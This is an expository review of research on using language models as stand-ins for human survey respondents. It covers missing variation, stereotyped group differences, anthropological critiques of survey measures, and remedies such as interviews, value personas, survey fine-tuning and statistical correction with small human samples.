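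Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, examined variation in people's concepts, which has little to do with opinions or demographic groups. In one task, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation", answering twice for each word. The repeated answers help show whether people differ from one another while each answers consistently, or whether they all share the same vague idea and choose differently each time. A simple tally would look the same in both cases. A hundred random draws from one model may well produce the second pattern, with the right overall spread of answers but no distinct individuals.

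Murthy and colleagues compared ten open models with people on this colour task and on judgments of similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. No model matched the variation between people on the colour task, and the few that matched it on similarity had no preference training. Models trained on human or AI preferences were generally no more diverse than their counterparts without that training, and often less diverse, although the Gemma models were an exception on the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than adding personas did. The researchers suggest that identity attributes may not be what makes people's concepts differ. If so, adding more demographic facts to a persona would do little to restore the missing variation.

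### Groups that look more alike than others

Models lose more of the variation within some groups than within others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each. The prompts asked for stories, biographies, social media profiles and ten other formats about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They then measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

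| Texts about | Similarity compared with texts about White Americans, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| African Americans | +0.33 |
| Asian Americans | +0.31 |
| Hispanic Americans | +0.18 |

These differences are modest, but they also appeared with six other measures of similarity. The exception was the comparison between Asian and White Americans, where the measure determined which group's texts were more alike. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men, though by only 0.04 standard deviations. The racial differences arose partly because the model wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority. But texts about minorities were still more alike when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things.

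The experiment had no human texts for comparison, so it doesn't show how varied the stories should have been. The labels may also have affected the result. Writers seldom mention that someone is White, which should have given the model a narrower range of examples for that label, but the texts about White Americans were the most varied. In the 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, personas of nearly every identity, including White people, varied less than real people with that identity. Models may therefore understate the variation among White Americans too, though less than among other groups.

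Lee and colleagues speculate that models are trained on fewer texts about some groups, or on texts that repeat the same stereotypes about them. Ziaei's results for Qwen models are a reason to be cautious about any explanation based only on how much has been written about a group. The Qwen models' retention differed by at most 0.08 between Western and other countries, while every other post-trained model in the study had a gap of at least 0.20. Nigerians are unlikely to be much better represented in Qwen's training text than in other models', so the choice of model and how its developers trained it must also matter.

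Psychologists have long found that people, too, tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later studies found that status also matters, and that members of less powerful groups often see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. A model could therefore have learned to portray African Americans as alike from outsiders' writing, African Americans' own writing, or both.

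## What survey answers leave out

None of the models in these studies matched the survey results. Many anthropologists would deny that a model represented Indonesian culture even if its simulated Indonesians matched real ones on every question in the World Values Survey (WVS), including the spread of opinion and the odd combinations of views that individuals hold. They don't think a questionnaire records the right kind of thing.

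### A wink and a cockfight

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy copies the wink to make fun of it. A film of their eyelids would show the same movement for all three.

In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) borrowed Ryle's example and his terms "thin description" and "thick description". A thin description gives only the bare behaviour, such as "he contracted his eyelid". A thick description includes what the act means to those involved, so it distinguishes the twitch from the wink, the parody and the rehearsal. Closing one eye on purpose is a wink only among people who share a convention that this counts as a secret signal, so the meaning isn't a private feeling that the winker adds to the movement.

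The best-known example of thick description is Geertz's *Deep play* (1972), about cockfights in a Balinese village. A thin description would say that two roosters with metal spurs fight, usually until one dies, while men bet on them. The owners and their allies make a central bet at even odds, and spectators bet among themselves at uneven odds. The central bet averaged 85 ringgits over 57 fights, about a month's wages for a labourer. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "deep play" to mean play with stakes so high that taking part is irrational, because losing would hurt more than winning would please.

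Geertz argued that in the big fights money stood for status. An owner bet with relatives and neighbours and risked his pride and standing in front of people who knew him, though nobody's rank changed. Geertz concluded that the cockfight was "a story they tell themselves about themselves", which no record of bets and dead roosters would reveal.

Another anthropologist, Ward Goodenough, had defined a culture as whatever people must know or believe to behave in ways its members accept. On this view, an ethnographer's job was to write rules that would let anyone who followed them pass for a member. People who build stand-ins have a similar aim, but they only require the stand-ins to pass for members when answering a questionnaire. Anthropologists disputed whether such rules captured what people really thought or were, as Geertz put it, "merely clever simulations". He rejected the whole approach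 because knowing how to wink isn't the same as winking, and his own aim was to converse with the people he studied rather than mimic them.

### The same answer in two places

WVS respondents rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Two people can both answer 10 and mean different things by it. One might live in a Nigerian town where nearly everyone she knows goes to church or mosque. To her, 10 is what any decent person would say, and answering 7 would be admitting a fault. The other might live in a Czech town where few of his neighbours believe in God. He may have converted at thirty, to his family's embarrassment, and by answering 10 he is telling the interviewer that he is not like them.

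The survey records a 10 for both people, although her answer expresses belonging and his expresses a break. Both answers also move their country towards the "traditional" end of the Inglehart–Welzel map, even though he has abandoned his family's tradition. A model that gave 10 for each of them would be scored as fully accurate. These two people are invented, and many Nigerians may mean by a 10 what he does, but the survey wouldn't show that either.

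*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes asking what something means to people from asking how much of it there is. The question about God is only of the second kind.

### What a perfect score would show

Researchers usually judge how faithfully a model stands in for a group by comparing its answers with the group's survey answers. Survey answers give little detail, and they are recorded in categories that the questionnaire's designers chose. Even a perfect match would therefore not show that the model captures what people mean by their answers.

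*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. In practice, each paper's dataset defined it. Researchers used questions about food or values to represent the culture, and most often used a region or a language to represent the group. The other groupings mostly followed Western debates about diversity, so researchers often studied race and gender but neglected caste.

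Yet Adilazuarda and colleagues call the use of measurable proxies a "wholly sensible strategy", because they doubt that anyone can give a single definition of culture precise enough to use. Comparison also requires asking everyone the same questions. *Deep play* can't show whether the Balinese care more about status than the Javanese do, or how many Balinese men find cockfights tedious.

Survey designers also test whether a question means the same thing in different places. They ask people in trial interviews what they took a question to mean, and they check whether answers to different questions are related in the same way across countries. If people who answered 10 for God tended to worship weekly in one country but not in another, the designers would have reason to doubt the comparison. Such checks led to Alemán and Woods's warning about the WVS value scales. But a statistical check can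 only show that a question works differently in two places, so someone still has to find out what the answers mean in each.

A defender of stand-ins could also reply that a substitute for a survey only has to do what the survey does. This is a good reply for survey substitutes, because a campaign that needs only a percentage doesn't need to know what people mean by their support. It doesn't work for value proxies, because using one involves a claim about the culture itself. Even with a perfect survey substitute, a pollster would have no respondents to ask to explain a puzzling result.

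The third reply is that anthropologists' own accounts are hard to check. Geertz admitted this, complaining that scholars in his tradition often treated an interpretation as something a reader either grasps or doesn't. He thought this was unacceptable for scholars who called their work a science. One of his main examples, a story about a trader and some stolen sheep in Morocco in 1912, came from an informant who told it in 1968. *Deeper Play* (2015) objects that Geertz's cockfight essay, after its first few pages, contains very little of the kind of description people admire it for.

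Schmer-Galunder's retelling of Geertz's account of cockfights describes owners who bet equal amounts at even odds although one bird is visibly outmatched. Geertz reported nearly the opposite, that people took great care to match the birds evenly when the stakes were high. His tallies support this. In fights with a central bet above 60 ringgits, the favourite won 12 and lost 11, compared with 21 and 13 in the smaller fights. Readers can catch the mistake because Geertz described the matching and printed the numbers, but they have no comparable way to check whether the fights were really about status.

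Because meaning is hard to measure, thick descriptions would make a poor benchmark, and researchers have good reason to keep using surveys. But survey scores still don't measure meaning.

### Seventeen kinds of music

Survey data does capture some of what an answer means, through the other answers that go with it and who gives it. For example, a musical taste can be "middlebrow" only if people rank other tastes above and below it. In *Distinction*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that taste is closely tied to social class. A faithful stand-in would have to reproduce both such patterns and the number of people who like jazz.

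In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models from early 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They took 9,249 Americans who had answered a 2012 survey on the arts and wrote a persona for each from age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. They told the model that the year was 2012 and asked whether it liked to listen to each of 17 music genres. They generated 60 sets of answers per person, or 554,940 in all.

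Real people liked about four of the 17 genres on average, while the personas liked seven or eight. The size of the error depended heavily on the genre:

| Share who like the genre | People | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 24% | 19% |
| Opera | 10% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 76% | 89% |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 99% | 95% |

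To see which tastes go together, Ma and colleagues calculated Cramér's *V* for each pair of genres. If *a* people like both genres, *b* and *c* like only one or only the other, and *d* like neither, then

$$V = \frac{|ad - bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

*V* is 0 if liking one genre is unrelated to liking the other, and 1 if knowing one answer always reveals the other. Its average over all 136 pairs was 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the models, but these similar averages hide large differences between individual pairs. The pairs' values among people and in the simulation correlated at only 0.06. Blues and classic rock had a *V* of 0.40 among people and 0.04 in the simulation, while hip-hop and bluegrass had a *V* of 0.07 among people and 0.61 in the simulation.

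Ma and colleagues describe the second kind of error as inventing associations between genres. But *V* has no sign, so 0.61 could mean either that personas who like bluegrass also like hip-hop or that they avoid it. Avoidance seems more likely because the models tied both genres so strongly to race. The next table compares people who were alike in the other recorded traits. Each of the models' figures is the gap among people plus the average error that Ma and colleagues estimated.

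| Gap in the share who like the genre, in percentage points | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bluegrass, White people compared with others | +12 | +50 |
| Hip-hop, White people compared with others | −11 | −43 |
| Pop, White people compared with others | +8 | −17 |
| Broadway musicals, women compared with men | +11 | +56 |
| Pop, women compared with men | +8 | +41 |
| Country, women compared with men | +5 | +1 |

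The models greatly exaggerated the differences that fit a stereotype. They nearly erased women's greater liking for country music and reversed the racial difference in pop. They also reproduced an older link between class and taste. Among people, income made no detectable difference to whether someone liked classical music, jazz, blues or opera, but the models' richer personas liked all four more.

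The models' lists of liked genres were less accurate for White, richer and better-educated respondents, although earlier work had suggested that models would do worst on minorities and on people with less money or education. The Western default found in the country studies therefore doesn't explain these errors.

Ma and colleagues suggest two causes, which their experiment can't test. The first is that post-training rewards agreeable answers, which may bias models toward answers that express liking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' estimates were about right for hip-hop and too low for reggae and Latin music. The second is that the web contains much talk about culture but little evidence of what people listen to. People write that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, so a model learns those associations. If this is right, silicon samples should do better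 on politics, which people argue about in writing, than on habits they seldom write about.

The survey's categories may also have contributed. "Folk music" could mean protest songs to one person and a grandmother's ballads to another, and a model may apply the label more broadly than the respondents did. Ma and colleagues cite the sociologist Dieter Vandebroeck's criticism that such surveys assume people sort music into the same categories as the questionnaire. They point out that faithful silicon samples could help, because researchers could ask about hundreds of particular artists or works without tiring human respondents, but the three models they tested aren't accurate enough for that.

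### Values in practice

If people's tastes lie partly in what they do, the same may be true of their values. Schmer-Galunder argues that values arise in social practice, and that it is a mistake to treat them as properties that a researcher can extract from behaviour and put on a scale. She describes three ways in which doing so distorts them:

- It treats different kinds of things as amounts of one thing. A close friend isn't a quantity of companionship that someone else could supply equally well.
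- It removes an act from the relationships that give it its significance, as a film of the eyelid does to a wink.
- It freezes something that takes time. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss studied societies in which people had to return gifts, but only after a delay. Returning a gift at once would have turned it into a transaction.

These examples show that a survey scale leaves something out, but it can still measure something useful. A farmer who would not sell her family's land at any price can truthfully tell an interviewer that land matters more to her than income. That answer leaves out her refusal to sell, but a politician planning to buy up farms would still benefit from knowing how many people give it.

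Schmer-Galunder also writes that thick descriptions extract and preserve values, which seems to contradict her claim that values can't be extracted. Her argument is more convincing if she means that a few numbers taken out of context can't convey what people value, while a long account of their lives can convey some of it. This argument is still an objection to value proxies, which provide only the numbers, but it leaves open whether a language model could help write the long account.

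### Models as interpreters

Kommers and colleagues propose using language models alongside human experts to make cultural context "legible at scale". They argue that large institutions can act only on what their records contain. A music streaming service, for example, records which songs a listener skips, but not whether she is working or entertaining friends. Institutions have relied on thin measures like this because only trained people could write and interpret thick descriptions, which include the context, and there were always too few of these people, but language models can now do part of the work.

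Kommers and colleagues' most concrete suggestion is to have a model do qualitative coding, a standard method in social science. A researcher who wants to find signs of distress in social media posts, for instance, first writes a detailed description of what counts as a sign. Assistants then score each post, perhaps from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). Each new study needs a new description, and writing one usually takes an expert. The model would write the description as well as apply it, and professional coders would score some of the same material as a check.

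Using a model to help interpret what people have said is different from using it as a silicon sample, which replaces what they say. For the question about God, researchers might ask thousands of Nigerians and Czechs to explain their answers, then use a model to sort the explanations. They would still need respondents, but they could ask open questions whose answers would take too long to code by hand.

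*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. The most relevant evidence it cites is research on dog whistles, political phrases that sound harmless to most listeners but carry a coded message for some. Language models can help distinguish coded uses from innocent ones. This is similar to telling a wink from a twitch, but people have written about dog whistles at length.

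Kommers and colleagues also warn that the proposal could produce another narrow measure that only appears deeper, or impose one way of seeing on people who don't share it. If it worked, a government could use it to search citizens' messages for disloyal meanings. The first problem is already present in the coding scheme, which ends by turning each description back into a number.

The proposed check against professional coders is also incomplete, because agreement would show that the model reads a text as trained outsiders do, but not that the people who wrote it would accept the reading. A convincing interpretation isn't enough either. Geertz warned against judging accounts of a culture by how well they hang together, since there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story". Language models can write a coherent interpretation of almost anything, including events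 that never happened.

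## Personal detail, survey training and statistical correction as remedies

Researchers have tried to make language models better stand-ins by telling them more about each person, describing people's values as well as their demographics, training the models on survey answers, and correcting their results with a small human sample. All four methods aim to improve survey scores, so they don't help with what survey answers leave out. But some of them substantially reduce exaggerated group differences and missing variation, which are serious faults even for someone who only wants a survey.

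### Interviewing each person

The most ambitious remedy replaces a persona's handful of attributes with a person's own account of their life. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour spoken interviews. An AI interviewer followed a script about life stories and views on current issues, which sociologists had written for another project, and added its own follow-up questions. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person.

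The participants and their simulated counterparts then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey. Because people don't always repeat themselves, the participants answered again two weeks later. GPT-4o gave a participant's original answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants themselves repeated it 81.25% of the time. The paper's best-known figure is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} = 0.85$$

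Simulations described as "85% as accurate as people's own consistency" therefore got nearly a third of the answers wrong. The ratio also has a high baseline, as the researchers' 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 shows. For the rerun, they first removed 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
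| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | about 72% | 0.91 |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Predicting the same answers for everyone already gives a ratio of 0.75. With the interview, Claude closed half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, a substantial gain. With only age, gender, race, ideology and party, Claude matched 61% of answers in a subset of 200 participants, hardly better than always predicting the most common answer.

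A ratio of 1 wouldn't mean a perfect copy, either. Someone who is torn about a law and says "favour" 80% of the time will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "favour" for her is right 80% of the time and scores 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68), even though its answers reflect none of her doubt.

The rerun also measured several of the faults that earlier studies had found in simulated samples:

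| | Claude with demographics | Claude with interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion retention | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Share of variance along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, as a multiple of the human effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Personal detail closed between 46% and 64% of each gap here. It reduces flattening and makes simulated people's views less uniformly partisan, but it eliminates neither problem. Park and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from facts that the model can look up in the interviews or reason from. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. Interview length mattered less than one might expect, since removing a random 80% of each transcript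 lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The 2024 version reported that interviews reduced differences in accuracy between racial groups. In the rerun with the new model, however, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 1.8 percentage points wider with interviews than with demographics. Gaps by political ideology did shrink when the prompt included survey answers. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

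### Digital twins in nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a much less encouraging test. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, made digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. To make each twin, they put one person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing misinformation to hiring by algorithm, and gave the twins the same tasks. They had registered all 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't select only the favorable ones afterwards.

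The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, with distance measured as a share of the scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers for each outcome.

| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
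| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Over 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 compared with 14 demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily produce. They did help the model rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

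- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people themselves.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographic facts.
- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for political moderates.
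- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins had knowledge their counterparts lacked and made fewer of the usual human errors of judgment.

People may be hard to predict from such data. The researchers also trained an ordinary statistical model for each outcome, using the same 500 answers and up to 650 people's responses to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no responses to the new question, ranked people about as well as this model did after training on roughly 180 people's responses. A twin can therefore help a researcher who has no data yet estimate who is more likely to agree, but it can't reliably predict what a particular person will say.

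### Why the two results differ

The main figures, 0.85 and 0.2, measure different things. Suppose Ana answers three questions with 1, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, Ben answers 2, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 for both. Across the three questions, the predictions correlate at 0.99 with each person's answers. But the model predicts the same answers for both people, even though they answered every question differently. The Columbia researchers point out that the interview study calculated correlations across questions in this way, whereas they calculated theirs across people. Counting exact matches has a similar weakness, as the ratio of 0.75 for a single set of answers shows.

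An earlier test of twins built from the same 500 questions found an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of people's own consistency. So the twins were not obviously worse than the interview-based simulations until Peng and colleagues asked harder questions and scored the answers differently.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the scoring. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and politics, which people also discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives, and its questions are well known enough to appear in training text. Many of the Columbia tasks were new. The twins reproduced a classic experiment on default options, in which people tend to keep the preselected option, but not a new version of it. Park and colleagues also found that personal detail didn't help on five economic games played for real money. Claude's average error on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.29 with interviews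 and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.28 for using the average choice as the prediction for every person.

In a smaller study with similar results, researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 77.6% of the time. The best score for predicting how they would respond to new circumstances was 68.6%, while the people's own consistency was 85.7%. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these new scenarios from 39.8% to 63.1%, but more rounds of interviewing lowered another model's accuracy from 61.8% to 59.0%. On health care, GPT-4o was good at predicting which way people would move if they changed their minds (88.9%), but no better than chance at predicting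 whether they would change them (49.4%).

Newer models may explain some of the remaining difference. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 showed the first two of the five distortions when given only demographics. When given interviews and survey answers, its answers matched the actual person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time. The Columbia team had tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1. Testing Claude on the team's 164 outcomes would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but nobody has yet reported those results.

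More detail can also add bias. DAPLab, a Columbia laboratory involved in the twin studies, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean when the detail came from participants' own words and answers, so its source may matter. Both large studies used only American participants, and the interviews were in English, so they provide little evidence on whether transcripts would help as much in simulating people from other cultures, such as Ethiopians.

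### Measured values

Survey data often include people's values but not their life stories. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) build personas from those values. For each real World Values Survey respondent from a country, they convert the answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into descriptive sentences. A model then gives its probabilities for other questions in the survey, and the researchers average these over all the personas. For Ghana, the model is given the stated values of a sample of Ghanaians, so it doesn't have to infer them from the country's name.

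The study tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, on Britain and nine countries at the edges of the cultural map, from Sweden and Japan to Jordan and Ghana. For most combinations of model and country, personas that stated someone's values predicted national averages better than demographic personas or a country's name. The gains were largest for countries where the older methods did badly, such as Ghana, and smaller for Britain, where they already did well. Adding nationality to a value persona made little difference. Value personas therefore reduce the Western default in country averages.

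It did not restore the full spread of opinion, so Abels and colleagues add a second step. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out but also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. They correct for this by tilting the probabilities back:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for option *k*, *r* is the option's number on the scale, and *β* is the value that restores the original average. The persona in the opening example has probabilities of 2%, 8%, 30%, 50% and 10% for five levels of worry about climate change, with an average of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 0.85. A temperature of 2 alone lowers the average to 3.39. Adding a *β* of about 0.16 changes the probabilities to 5%, 11%, 25%, 38% and 20%, which restores the average to 3.58 and raises the standard deviation to 1.08.

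The researchers choose *T* by comparing the model with human answers to the other questions. The adjusted answers came much closer to the human variance. But the formula only widens each persona's uncertainty, so it can't supply missing information about which Ghanaians disagree or why.

Value personas may also strengthen over-determination, since the models that Suchecki and Florès tested relied too heavily on stated values. This error can go unnoticed in a national average. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not necessarily predict individuals accurately, and they tested it only on questions from the same survey that supplied the values.

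### Anthropological prompting

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tried a method borrowed from anthropology instead of adding more data about people. Their prompt tells the model about concepts such as insider and outsider perspectives, kinship, social class and cultural relativism. It then gives a persona, such as a married man from Fayoum, and asks for a paragraph of reasoning before the answer.

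They tested it on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, using Egyptian personas and English prompts. Exact matches with the real respondents rose from 24.4% to 28.4%, and a score that gives partial credit for near misses rose from 0.483 to 0.510. Matches were rare partly because the researchers dropped any question on which a similar American had given the same answer as the Egyptian. The scores also became more even across social classes and education levels.

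It is unclear how much of this gain came from the anthropology, because the ordinary prompt asked for an answer with no reasoning and the study had no third prompt that asked for reasoning without the anthropology. In the main experiment, translating the ordinary prompt into Arabic helped at least as much, raising exact matches from 23.4% to 28.6%. The study also has no results for other countries, and prompts that work for one country don't reliably work for others. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), adding personas brought two models closer to people's answers and moved four further away. Averaged over the models, personas helped slightly for India and the United States, made almost no difference for Brazil and tended to hurt for Britain and South Africa.

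AlKhamissi and colleagues compare their prompt to long-term fieldwork and say it guides the model to think as though it had done such fieldwork. But fieldwork changes an anthropologist's mind because the people there say and do things she didn't expect. The prompt contains nothing any Egyptian has said, so it can only help the model make better use of what it has already learned.

### Training on people's answers

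Fine-tuning on survey data adds new information because each training example pairs a group and a question with the answers that people gave. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains models on SubPOP, a collection of public opinion results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, to predict how a subpopulation's answers are distributed across the options. If 70% of a group agree, the target is 70% rather than "agree", so the model isn't rewarded for giving everyone the majority's view.

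The important test of a stand-in is whether it works for people and questions that were not in its training data. The SubPOP paper reports that its gains carry over to new subpopulations, later survey waves and different survey families. Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Ziaei reports that their best model's predictions for unseen studies were 26% closer to the human distributions than those of the model they started from. In Singapore, training on some subgroups also made models much better at predicting the answers of other subgroups.

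Trained models seem to predict answers to new questions less well than answers from new samples. Ziaei describes a model by Kim and Lee that could fill in Americans' opinions for years when the General Social Survey had not asked a question, but did less well on questions the survey had never asked. Abels and colleagues likewise say that trained models generalise less well to unseen questions. This is compatible with the SubPOP result, since training can improve predictions on new questions, but by less than on familiar ones.

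Training a model on human behaviour in general hasn't always transferred to simulating specific people. Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, predicts choices in such experiments better than existing cognitive models. But the digital twins that the Columbia researchers built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

Results also depend on the kind of data the model is given. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Claude, on their participants' own responses. Given demographics, interviews and survey answers, it closed a median of 69% of the gaps between demographic prompting and people, more than the 53.5% that Claude closed without training. Given only demographics, it closed 28%. On the economic games, both trained versions gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Ziaei's training on World Values Survey answers also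 made responses more accurate but less varied, and mixing in a second model restored only part of the variation. Survey training corrects errors in averages and distributions fairly well, but a buyer should check the variation in answers separately.

### Correcting the model with a small sample

A researcher can measure a model's error and subtract it instead of improving the model. According to Ziaei, Krsteski and colleagues (2026) found that synthetic answers alone biased survey estimates by 24% to 86%. They used a set of human responses to correct the estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues had published a general method of this kind, prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

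The researcher has a model answer for *N* personas that represent the whole group. She also asks *n* real members of the group, chosen at random, and has the model answer for personas built from those same people. If *y* is a person's answer and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for someone with attributes *x*, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j)}_{\text{model's average for the group}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)}_{\text{average error on the people asked}}$$

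Suppose a language model answers for 10,000 personas, and 62% support a law. A researcher also surveys 200 real people and finds that 52% support it, while the model predicted 60% for the same people. The model's estimate for this group was 8 points too high, so she subtracts 8 from 62 and reports 54%. On average over many samples, this correction gives the right answer however biased the model is.

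The corrected figure can be less precise than the 52% obtained without the model. If the model's answers correlate with people's at 0.2, as the digital twins' did, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 people alone, because subtracting a poor prediction from each answer adds more noise than it removes. In this example, the correction reduces the standard error only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

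A refined version avoids the loss by giving the model a weight *λ*:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\big)$$

The first term is the average of the people asked. The bracket is the difference between the model's averages for the whole group and for the people asked, here 62 minus 60. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is also about 0.2, and the estimate is 52.4%. When there are many personas, the best weight makes *n* interviews as informative as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) interviews without a model, where *ρ* is the correlation:

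| Correlation between model and people | What 200 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 556 |

At the correlation found in the twin studies, a model that answers for 10,000 personas saves the researcher eight interviews. A model that predicts individuals well could save her hundreds, so the individual correlation matters even to pollsters who care only about percentages.

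The method corrects only the statistic the researcher applies it to, usually an average, and leaves the simulated respondents as flat or exaggerated as before. It also needs a new sample for each question, because models err in different directions on different topics. If only ten of the 200 people belong to a religious minority, the estimate for that minority has a standard error of around 16 points unless the model predicts its members' answers well. Small groups that seldom answer surveys are therefore the hardest to correct for.

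### Which remedies still need people

| Remedy | What it mainly improves | Whom researchers must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Match to individuals, spread, links between answers | Every person they simulate |
| Value personas | National averages outside the West | A sample of the country, about its values |
| Adjusting the spread | Variance of the answers | People who have answered other questions |
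| Anthropological prompting | Accuracy for Egypt, in one test | Nobody |
| Survey training | Averages and distributions | Many people, though not necessarily members of the group |
| Statistical correction | Bias in a particular estimate | A random sample of the group, for each question |

Anthropological prompting is the only remedy that needs no human answers, but it has the weakest evidence. Survey training is the only well-supported remedy that might work for a group nobody has surveyed. Researchers would still have to survey some of the group's members to find out whether it had worked.

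These costs are not always prohibitive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 in all, and could then ask the simulations any number of questions. They recommend this approach when many later questions will cover the same topics as the interview.

### Are the obstacles tractable?

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that five obstacles to simulating people with language models can be addressed: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by processes unlike human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. Most studies, they say, had used only a small fraction of the available methods, so disappointing results were weak evidence of what was possible. They recommend rich personal context, training on social science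 data, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. They are less keen on explicit demographic labels, and note that names, the usual alternative, also suggest class.

Some later evidence supports these remedies. Adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved most of the faults that Park and colleagues measured, and the prediction prompts in the country studies usually beat role-play. Other kinds of AI model may also help. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested a new class of models that return probabilities over a fixed set of options. In a spending survey, economic games and a labour-market experiment, the best of them reproduced human variation more closely than language models did, though they did less well at predicting the most common choice in the games.

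Other evidence suggests that better models won't be enough. With demographic prompts, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread in human answers in Park and colleagues' tests, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30% of it. In the economic games, personal detail didn't reduce hyper-rationality, and training replaced it with excessive generosity. The low ceiling in the twin studies is a different obstacle. If 500 of a person's answers are little help in predicting their response to a new question, no model can find the missing information in the prompt.

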